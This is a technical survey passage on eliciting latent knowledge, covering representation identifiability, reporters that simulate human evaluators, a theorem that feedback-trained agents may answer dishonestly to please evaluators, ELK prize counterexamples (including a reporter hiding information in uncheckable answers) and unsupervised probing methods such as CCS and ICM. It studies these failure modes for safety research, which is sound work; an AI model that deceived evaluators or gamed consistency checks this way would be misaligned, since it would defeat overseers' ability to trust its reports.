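Statistical identifiability means getting the same representation each time, while structural identifiability means getting the correct one. Both definitions assume that the model perfectly minimises the expected loss, but real training on finite data only approaches that minimum.

Nelson and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, everyone who fits a line by least squares gets $y = x - \tfrac16$. The slope and intercept are statistically identifiable, although no straight line generated the data.

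Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, at least for transformations that stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor. For example, if the representations from two training runs can each be rotated to within $\delta$ of the true variables, then one can be rotated to within $2\delta$ of the other.

The statistical kind is enough for reusing a reporter. Both models can process the same inputs, so engineers can estimate $h$ by comparing the two sets of activations, without new human labels. They then apply the old reporter to $h(f_{\theta'}(x))$. If moving the state by one unit changes the reporter's score by at most $k$, the new score differs from the old one by at most $k\epsilon$. With $k = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the difference is at most 0.1, so a yes-or-no answer with a threshold of 0.5 can flip only if the old score was between 0.4 and 0.6.

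Running a reporter on a new model without this conversion is a poor test of its honesty. Christiano and colleagues imagine a direct translator that checks whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If a new predictor uses those variables for something else, the translator's answers will be gibberish. A human simulator reads only the footage, so it keeps giving plausible answers as long as the new predictor represents footage in the same way. They therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. But a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising what the intended predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other, which is easy if the intended predictor has a short description.

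### How much a middle layer can vary

The earlier statement about a language model's last hidden layer, that equal predictions fix it up to a linear map, has a short proof. Let $\eta(x)$ be that layer's activations after the text $x$, and let $t(y)$ be the output vector for a possible next token $y$. The hidden layer enters the log-probabilities linearly:

$$\log q(y \mid x) - \log q(y_0 \mid x) = \eta(x) \cdot \big(t(y) - t(y_0)\big).$$

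If the layer has $n$ dimensions, we can use $n$ tokens whose difference vectors $t(y) - t(y_0)$ are linearly independent in both models, and stack those vectors into matrices $B$ and $B'$. If the two models have identical next-token probabilities, then $B\eta(x) = B'\eta'(x)$, so $\eta(x) = B^{-1}B'\eta'(x)$. Nelson and colleagues credit this result to Roeder and colleagues. The result does not apply to earlier layers, because their effect on the output is nonlinear.

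Their own main theorem covers those layers by limiting how much the rest of the network distorts distances. Call the layers up to the chosen one the encoder $f$ and the rest the decoder $g$. For nearby states $z$ and $z'$, the theorem requires

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\lVert z - z' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(z) - g(z') \rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\lVert z - z' \rVert.$$

With $L = 0$ the decoder preserves these distances exactly, and with $L = 1$ it can double or halve them. If independent runs also end up with the same outputs, their middle layers match up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift) within

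$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two representations, and $c_D$ is a constant that depends only on the number of latent dimensions $D$.

The proof compares two runs by mapping the first model's code to the shared output through its decoder $g$, then mapping that output to the second model's code through the inverse of the second decoder. Each map distorts distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so together they distort them by at most $(1+L)^2 = 1 + 2L + L^2$. The representations must fill a convex region so that a limit on the distortion of short distances also limits the distortion of long ones. By a known theorem in geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is then close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly.

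The numerical guarantee is very weak. For three latent dimensions, Nelson and colleagues give $c_3 \approx 18.8$. If the decoder distorts distances by 1%, so that $L = 0.01$, the permitted error is about 2.7 times $\Delta$, which is larger than the whole cloud of representations. The permitted error falls below $\Delta$ only if the distortion is under about 0.14%. The theorem is better evidence for a tendency for consistency to increase as distortion decreases than for the consistency of any particular network.

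The theorem's assumptions also exclude the case that matters most for eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a thief's fake feed shows the diamond on its pedestal in two internal states, but the diamond is really there in only one. If the predicted footage is the same, $g$ sends both states to the same output, and the left-hand inequality fails. The theorem then places no limit on how differently two runs might store the diamond's absence, or on whether they store it at all. The inequality might still hold if the theft eventually affects the footage, as when the thief's fake screen later rips in an example from Christiano and colleagues. But if the effect is faint, $L$ has to be large. To infer a representation's invariance from the predictor's behaviour, Sevetlidis similarly has to assume that the head never gives two relevant representations the same output.

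### Removing the rotation and recovering the true variables

A rigid match still leaves each model with its own axes. Nelson and colleagues remove this ambiguity by applying whitening and then linear ICA to the representations. Whitening comes first because some models, such as language models at their last layer, are identifiable only up to an arbitrary linear map. After whitening, both codes have variance 1 in every direction, and the only linear maps that preserve this are rotations and reflections. ICA then picks the axes, leaving only the order and signs of the variables open. If the original representations matched within $\epsilon$, the new ones match within

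$$\epsilon' = K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2.$$

The constants grow if the representations hardly vary in some direction, or if ICA's best axes are only slightly better than neighbouring ones.

Translation using ICA can work even if the activations are not mixtures of truly independent variables. ICA only has to find a clear optimum in each code, which it could not do if the activations were normally distributed. The resulting axes can therefore be reproducible even if they don't correspond to anything in the world.

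Nelson and colleagues add assumptions about the world to recover the true variables. The true variables must be independent and not normally distributed, and the process that turns them into observations must distort distances by only a limited factor. The model must also reconstruct its inputs perfectly. The earlier proof then applies with this process in place of the second model's decoder and the true variables in place of its code.

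The paper illustrates its assumption about distances with a picture of a white square on a black background. Moving the square slightly to the right turns a thin strip of pixels white on its right side and another strip black on its left. The same number of pixels change wherever the square is, so the picture preserves distances in the square's position, up to a constant factor. If the square's size can vary too, the same movement changes more pixels when the square is large. For sizes that differ by up to a factor of 4, the paper's bound allows distances to stretch or shrink by a factor of 2. That puts even this simple example far outside the range where the numerical guarantee is informative.

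### What the experiments measured

In the first experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder reduced an image to two numbers. A setting $\alpha$ capped the decoder's distortion at a factor of $1/\alpha^3$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the factor is at most 1.37, and at $\alpha = 1$ the network is linear and distorts nothing. The team trained 10 pairs at each of six settings and discarded 11 of the 60 for poor reconstruction. Pairs with less distortion matched more closely after the best rigid alignment, as the theorem predicts, even though reconstruction was imperfect. The team fitted the predicted curve's scale to the data, so the experiment supports the trend but not the size of the bound.

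In the second experiment, Nelson and colleagues took pairs of existing models with the same kind of architecture, loss and data, and looked for the best map from one model's representations to the other's. The table gives the average remaining error as a share of the largest distance between any two representations. For ICA, they processed each model's representations separately and then matched only the order and signs of the results. Masked autoencoders are image models that learn to fill in hidden patches, Pythia is a family of open language models, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

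| Pair of models | Order and sign only | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders of different sizes | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA closed between 25% and 59% of the gap between matching only order and sign and using the best rigid map. That is a real achievement because ICA did not compare the two models' activations input by input, but much of the mismatch remained. The errors don't clearly support Nelson and colleagues' description of the language models' linear alignment as excellent. The theory predicts an exact linear match for perfectly trained language models at this layer, but the remaining error is 0.131, more than three times that of the first pair of masked autoencoders.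 Nelson and colleagues also measured all these errors on the data they had used to fit the maps, so errors on new inputs could be larger.

The third experiment tested whether the recovered variables were the true ones, using four sets of images whose generating factors are known. The main score, modularity, is highest when each learned variable encodes only one true factor. Averaged over the four sets, plain autoencoders scored 0.39, the best of three specialised methods 0.59, and plain autoencoders followed by ICA 0.65. On the one set of real photographs, which show a robotics rig, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, while a specialised method reached 0.51. In the fuller results, a model with discrete latent variables scored 0.95 on a set of simple coloured shapes, where the ICA method scored 0.78. These are all best-case scores, because Nelson and colleagues used the true factors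 to choose the best training settings, as is usual in this benchmark. *Who Guards the Guardians?* also warns that several standard scores of this kind measure recovery properly only when the data and the encoder meet particular conditions.

The last experiment has no known true factors, but it bears most directly on reporters. Drug researchers photograph cells after switching off a gene and train classifiers to tell altered cells from unaltered ones. Differences between laboratories, microscopes and batches make this harder. Nelson and colleagues transformed a large masked autoencoder's representations of such images in several ways, then trained classifiers on some plates of cells and tested them on others. On the scale they used, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the gene EIF3H, the original representation scored 0.682, whitening raised this to 0.724, and whitening followed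 by ICA reached 0.749. Whitening followed by a random rotation reached only 0.725.

A rotation loses no information, so any difference between the last two results comes from the classifier. The classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one variable at a time, so rotating the axes changes which functions a small tree can represent. Across the six genes tested, the ICA axes beat the random ones by 0.02 to 0.04. The arbitrary encoding therefore did only slightly worse, in a setting where the labels were correct and plentiful.

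### Would the true variables be enough?

There is still a good argument for trying to recover the true variables. If training found them up to order and sign, and "the diamond is present" were one of them, a search for the right reporter would have only as many candidates as there are variables. In the two-variable illustration, the infinite family $aD + (1-a)S$ would shrink to $D$ and $S$, with no meaningless blends of the two. The scale of the code would also no longer matter.

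But $S$ may well be on the list. What the camera shows is as real a part of the process that generates the footage as the diamond is, and it fits every label. $S$ depends on $D$, so a list with both violates the independence assumption. We could instead describe the same world with separate variables for the diamond's presence and for tampering, and treat the picture as their joint effect. But these two variables are not independent either, because thieves tamper with cameras in order to take diamonds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that we can recover them.

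The human concept may also not be among the variables. In the Game of Life example, the predictor already has the true variables, which are the cells of the grid. The direct translator and the human simulator are both functions of the same grid histories, so even perfect structural identifiability does not help choose between them. In the proof by Friedl and colleagues, agreeing on the variables does not help either.

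A short list of reporters would help most in finding the cases that need attention. In a large network, so many reporters fit the labels that some disagree about almost any new case, which makes disagreement a poor way to find those cases. If only $D$ and $S$ remain, they disagree exactly when the camera is wrong about the diamond. One trustworthy label on such a case would settle which of the two to use, but the vault's owner needs a reporter because people cannot reliably label those cases.

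## Can human feedback single out the honest reporter?

To single out the direct translator, developers must either get trustworthy labels for cases where its answers differ from the human simulator's or train in a way that favors one reporter over another when both fit the training data.

Christiano and colleagues first looked for better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the footage, and then label the result. Suppose a person who looked could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer gets some labelled cases wrong, while the direct translator gets them right.

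Unfortunately, so does a reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach the operators more, but some gap may remain, because training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow.

### A theorem about feedback on behaviour

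Friedl and colleagues proved a general version of this difficulty. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. The diagram has chance variables for facts about the environment, decision variables for what the agent does, and utility variables for what training rewards. Arrows into a decision variable show what the agent can observe when it decides.

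Their running example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, along with a question $Q$, and gives an answer $D$. Sunshine, $Y$, influences the measurements, but neither the reporter nor the developers observe it directly. The developers can check an answer about the measured temperature against the reading, but they have no such check for sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the utility $U$.

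The environment can also change. For example, the reports may start coming from a hotter country. Formally, an agent is a map from each possible change to a policy, which is a rule for choosing answers. It is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected utility under every change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the agent learns of this. If the developers reward correct answers about the actual wind, which they check at another station, a robustly capable agent will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from whatever else it knows.

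An honest agent, as defined earlier, answers with the value most probable in its own model. Rewarding true answers seems a sensible way to get one. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if the agent's observations settle the answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent can act almost optimally under many changes to its environment only if it has learned a nearly accurate causal model of that environment.

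But training rewards the answers that an evaluator approves. Let $E$ be the evaluator's best guess, and let $y^*$ be the most probable value of $Y$ given what the agent observes. Two different goals are then possible:

$$U_{\text{true}} = \mathbf{1}[D = y^*], \qquad U_{\text{eval}} = \mathbf{1}[D = E].$$

If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. For example, an evaluator might infer sunshine from any high temperature, even when the other readings point to a hot, overcast day. A robustly capable agent then answers "sunny" because that answer earns the reward, even though it believes the day is overcast.

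The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under a change that training never includes. During training $E$ always equals $y^*$, so the same policies are optimal for $U_{\text{eval}}$ and $U_{\text{true}}$. An agent that is optimal for $U_{\text{eval}}$ under every change is also optimal for $U_{\text{true}}$ in training, but it answers $E$ when the new change makes $E$ and $y^*$ differ. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce this evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

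The proof is short because most of the result follows from the indifference assumption. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. The theorem shows that developers who rely on correct feedback need a separate argument that their training process has a built-in bias toward honesty. It does not apply to processes that have such a bias, and it does not estimate how often training would produce the evaluation simulator.

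Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based strategy that looks only at the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty. Their result does not rule out strategies that use the model's internals, and they suggest interpretability methods as a possible source of feedback. Encoding ambiguity is a problem for these strategies, though it does not affect feedback on answers. A strategy that rewards agreement between the model's answer and its internal belief must first find that belief, and a method that finds it in one model can misread a re-encoded copy.

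The impossibility holds even though the theorem assumes that the developers and the agent share the same named variables, so that a question about "sunshine" refers to one definite thing. Friedl and colleagues are unsure what it would mean, without this shared language, to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. A strategy that looks inside a real network must also establish the link between names and internal states, which the theorem assumes.

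### Penalties on how the reporter works

Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that training must use more than the reporter's behaviour, and proposed several penalties based on the reporter's structure. They rejected a penalty as soon as they could describe one coherent case in which training would still choose a bad reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty is not guaranteed to work, but give little evidence of how often it would.

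One proposal is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human inference, while the direct translator only needs to specify how a few human concepts appear in the predictor. However, the human simulator's length depends on the human model, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows, but the direct translator's length has no obvious limit. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields and the question is how many people are in the room, the translation may have to pass through atoms, molecules and solid objects. At some point it becomes longer than the model of human inference.

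Computation time seems more promising. The simulator must work out what a person would conclude, whereas the predictor has already done the inference that the translator needs. But looking up an answer in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables could be slow, and the simulator would be faster if the training cases required only easy human inference. Adding very hard problems does not necessarily help, since both reporters could fail on an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever choice of training cases might still give the translator a lasting advantage, but they left the question open.

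They also considered penalising reporters that read variables the predictor computes late. The predictor may work out that a robber takes the diamond long before it works out what the camera will show at the end. The direct translator can answer at the earlier point, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the footage. The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, the predictor has determined that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as it can establish either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it finishes sooner than an honest one. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty rewards it.

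The last of these proposals compares answers across inputs. Two plans might be nearly identical, except that the tampering is visible in only one. A simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the inconsistency might make people suspicious. But a bad reporter could instead give whatever set of answers looks consistent to human checkers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a set always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. Finding it may also take less computation than translating from a sufficiently complicated predictor. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

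These penalties differ in how much they depend on the model's encoding. The reporters $T$ and $T \circ h^{-1}$ from the previous section give identical answers, so a penalty on answers is the same for both, but a penalty on length or running time may differ. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the direct translator takes 600,000. An engineer re-encodes only the variables that the simulator ignores, in a way that takes 500,000 bits to undo. The simulator is unchanged, but the translator may need up to 1,100,000 bits, so the complexity penalty can switch from favoring the translator to favoring the simulator. The translator needs fewer extra bits if a later layer undoes the re-encoding and the reporter can read the result there.

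| Penalty | Can re-encoding the predictor change which reporter it favours? |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Yes, if decoding lengthens one reporter more than the other |
| Computation time | Yes, if decoding slows one reporter more than the other |
| Late-computed variables | Yes, if the new code combines early variables with late ones |
| Inconsistent answers | Not by itself, but yes when combined with a penalty on time or complexity |

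### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 more received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples published by then. The organisers had a new counterexample for each main family of proposals, and several of these depend on the predictor's encoding.

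Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change continuously with the state of the world. In a series of thefts, for example, a robber might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth. Training could penalise such jumps between cases where the predictor's internal states are similar. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. The direct translator's answers would then jump too, because adding the word "not" changes the predictor's internal state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

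Several entrants proposed penalizing the reporter for depending on more than a few of the predictor's activations. This works if each kind of fact has a fixed place in the state. But a predictor could instead list claims in the order it inferred them, so that the fact about the diamond is in a different place each time. The reporter then has to choose where to look for each input, and this penalty also fails in the careful robber's case.

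Others proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, hoping that a small update to an honest reporter would keep it honest. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may start to use a fundamentally different method of prediction, which at first has little influence on its output. The direct translator then needs an entirely new part all at once, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part.

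Other proposals would reward reporters whose answers help another AI system, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. A human simulator leaves out much of what the predictor represents, so its answers should be less useful. However, a dishonest reporter can hide information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

One idea from the contest, since tested in a small experiment, is to train a reporter on judgments from a series of better and better evaluators so that it might extrapolate to an ideal one. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model might learn to simulate an evaluator only somewhat better than those in training, who could still miss some tampering. If each label came with the evaluator's quality, the model might instead learn how labels vary with quality, and behave badly at a quality absent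 from the data.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes an experiment with this kind of labelling. A language model had to judge a user's answers to one-digit sums, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which was outside the training range. The false-positive rate, which measures how readily the model accepts wrong answers, was 47.9% without these descriptions and 21.6% with them. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages. Of the nine runs, which differed only in their random seed, six learned to follow the description and three stayed sycophantic, so the same feedback led to different behaviour outside the training range.

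### Searching for truth by its logical consistency

A different approach does without human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average activation for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. It then trains a linear probe that assigns the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. For each question, the probe tries to minimise

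$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had already trained on most of these sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. This substantially misled only one model, UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe can recover correct answers that a model's output does not give.

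Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to satisfy the same consistency conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Let $h(q)$ be such a feature, with value 0 or 1, and set $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The first term of the loss is then $[h(q) - h(q)]^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. In the vault example, "the camera shows a diamond" and "the diamond is there" both have zero loss.

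A second theorem in the same paper applies to any probe. Replacing the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ on any set of questions flips the probe's answers to those questions but leaves a symmetrised version of the loss unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues compare their results to the theorem of Locatello and colleagues on disentanglement, and the same limitation applies. The proofs show that the bad solutions exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them.

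Their experiments show that training does find some of them. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS and two standard clustering methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The clustering methods mostly identified which word the prompt contained, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

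In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave a random opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, example answers showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their starting points, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. The two clustering methods mostly gave the right answer in this experiment. A supervised probe worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers.

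Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment may track Alice's opinion, or it may only detect whether two sentiment words in the prompt match.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and principal component analysis (PCA) give the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. PCA picks the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use logical consistency. If CCS also succeeds by finding high-variance directions, it favours whichever variable the model stores on a larger scale, as the smallest-norm reporter did in the example with $D$ and $S$.

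Burns hoped that only a few features would look like truth, so that people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. The human simulator reports one such set. Adding more rules of logic would not exclude it unless human beliefs about the vault broke those rules.

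### Coherence at a larger scale

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by changing how it normalises the activations, so that prominent irrelevant features would have less influence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, changed the objective instead. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels $y_i$ for a whole set of examples $x_i$ that the language model finds easy to predict from one another. It maximises

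$$\alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction occurs, for instance, if two different answers to the same sum both have the label "true". The search typically starts with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels.

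| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The given labels were reference answers, except that each label for the replies came from a single crowd worker. The last task bears most directly on eliciting latent knowledge. Human annotators were only about 60% accurate on it, so ICM's labels cannot simply reproduce the judgment of people like them. On the other tasks, a simulation of a well-informed person would also score well, so high accuracy does not distinguish such a simulation from a direct translator.

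Wen and colleagues also tested their method, ICM, on a task they expected it to fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and it was not given this rule.

Another result suggests that coherence can expose deception. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a small model with 0.6 billion parameters judged solutions written by GPT-5. Deceptive solutions fooled the small model when it graded them directly, but they got lower scores on a measure of how well the solutions fit together, computed with the same model.

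A harder test uses questions where something other than truth is both prominent and coherent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built sets of such questions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and used them to test CCS, PCA, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and probes trained on easy labelled questions. In the first test, a model had to tell correct from incorrect maths solutions, and a character in the prompt agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation as the distraction, most lost less than 5 points, and with a change of tense, less than 2. This fits the idea that the loss depends on how prominent the distraction is.

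Canavan and colleagues then used political statements that had both a factual rating and a political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the factual rating. This was still true of nearly every method when the prompt asked about factual correctness, and the only exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions.

People who look for rare sabotage will mostly have harmless examples, so Canavan and colleagues also trained on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe. No method that used these examples scored above 0.75 at telling malicious commands from safe ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, which have no correct answer, they were about as confident about the politics as about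 the maths. Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably. The study did not include methods that fine-tune the whole model, like the one Wen and colleagues used.

A coherent set of labels also need not be the model's own view of the facts, because many points of view can be coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to produce labels for separate personas in opinion surveys, and models given these labels answered consistently and accurately for each persona. This is useful for representing different people's values. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which covers 482 training runs on models deliberately given faults such as sycophancy, warns that training for consistency can reinforce an existing fault.

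Agreement between answers is a weak check for the same reason. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two families of leading models on financial questions and varied the conditions in ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. The researchers could identify these errors because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the correct answers, such as when people use these methods to look for crimes by an AI system that humans would not notice, a method can fail without any sign until the consequences appear.

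## Do architecture and training pick one representation out of the equivalent ones?

Training can produce the same code in every run even when many codes satisfy the objective equally well, because the architecture, weight penalties and optimiser treat those codes differently. For example, a ReLU between two layers is enough to block most re-encodings that blend units.

Without a nonlinearity, a penalty on squared weights can narrow the choice of representation. One example is the earlier pair of linear layers that computes the camera discrepancy $c$, in the case where its input is $(d, c)$.

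| Hidden layer stores | Squared weights, first layer | Squared weights, second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(d,\; c)$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $(d, c)$ rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $(2d+c,\; d+c)$ | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| $c$ alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty rules out $(2d+c, d+c)$ but doesn't distinguish the plain code from its rotation. The network with the lowest penalty drops $d$ altogether, since the output doesn't depend on it. A penalty can therefore reduce the ambiguity by removing facts from the internal state, so that they can no longer be read there.

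Plain gradient descent doesn't favour particular axes, but some other optimisers do. If we rotate a linear layer's initial code and the weights that read it, every later step of gradient descent is rotated in the same way. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its first step is about equally long along every axis. Suppose the weights that read $d$ and $c$ should change in the proportion $(3, 1)$. Adam's first step goes in the direction $(1, 1)$. In the rotated code $(t_1, t_2)$, the same change is $(1.41, 2.83)$ and Adam again steps along $(1, 1)$, but in the original code that step is $(1.41, 0)$. The two networks therefore start to learn different functions, even though they computed the same one before training.

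### How a variational autoencoder gets its axes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes instead of a single code, and whose decoder works from a random sample from that distribution. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard normal. Rotating a standard normal doesn't change it, so the probability model alone can't determine the axes of the code space.

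In practice VAEs often learn sensible axes anyway. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) traces this to a computational shortcut. The encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a variance but no correlations with the others, so the encoder's covariance matrix is diagonal.

The linear case shows the effect exactly. Suppose the decoder computes $x = Wz$ plus noise with variance 1 in each measurement. Given $x$, the correct distribution over $z$ has the inverse covariance matrix

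$$\Lambda = I + W^{\top}W.$$

The best diagonal distribution falls short of the true log-likelihood by

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i \log \Lambda_{ii} - \log\det\Lambda\Big).$$

This gap is zero only if $\Lambda$ is diagonal, which happens when the latent variables move the reconstruction in perpendicular directions.

Take two uncorrelated measurements with variances 10 and 2. One decoder uses a separate latent variable for each, and another uses the same code rotated by 45 degrees. Both give the data exactly the same probability, but their matrices differ:

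$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda' = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have determinant 20. The diagonal entries multiply to 20 in the first and 36 in the second, so the rotated code has a gap of $\tfrac12\log(36/20) \approx 0.29$ on every input. Training can remove this gap by rotating the code back to the principal components. Rolínek and colleagues showed that a similar effect occurs locally in nonlinear decoders.

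However, this preference depends on the variances and the encoder. If both measurements had variance 10, $\Lambda$ would be diagonal after any rotation and the axes would again be arbitrary. An encoder that could represent correlations would have no gap at any angle. Principal components also reflect how much the measurements change, regardless of what people care about. In footage of the vault, switching off a lamp changes far more pixels than replacing the diamond with a replica.

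Such preferences can be unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained 12,000 image models using six methods, all of them VAEs with diagonal encoders. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with poor settings and a good seed could outscore one with good settings and a bad seed. One plausible reason the seed matters so much is that factors such as horizontal and vertical position change an image by similar amounts, which is close to the case of equal variances.

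### Do separately trained networks converge?

Larger networks trained on broader data might differ less in the representations they learn. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

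Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each item $i$, they found the $k = 10$ most similar items in each model, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and averaged the overlap:

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Better language models overlapped more with vision models on this measure, known as mutual nearest neighbours.

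The overlap was small, though, and it shrinks when the items have more possible neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. For one pair of models, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 items, so the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten neighbours. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Scores stayed stable for pairs of models that both processed images or both processed text.

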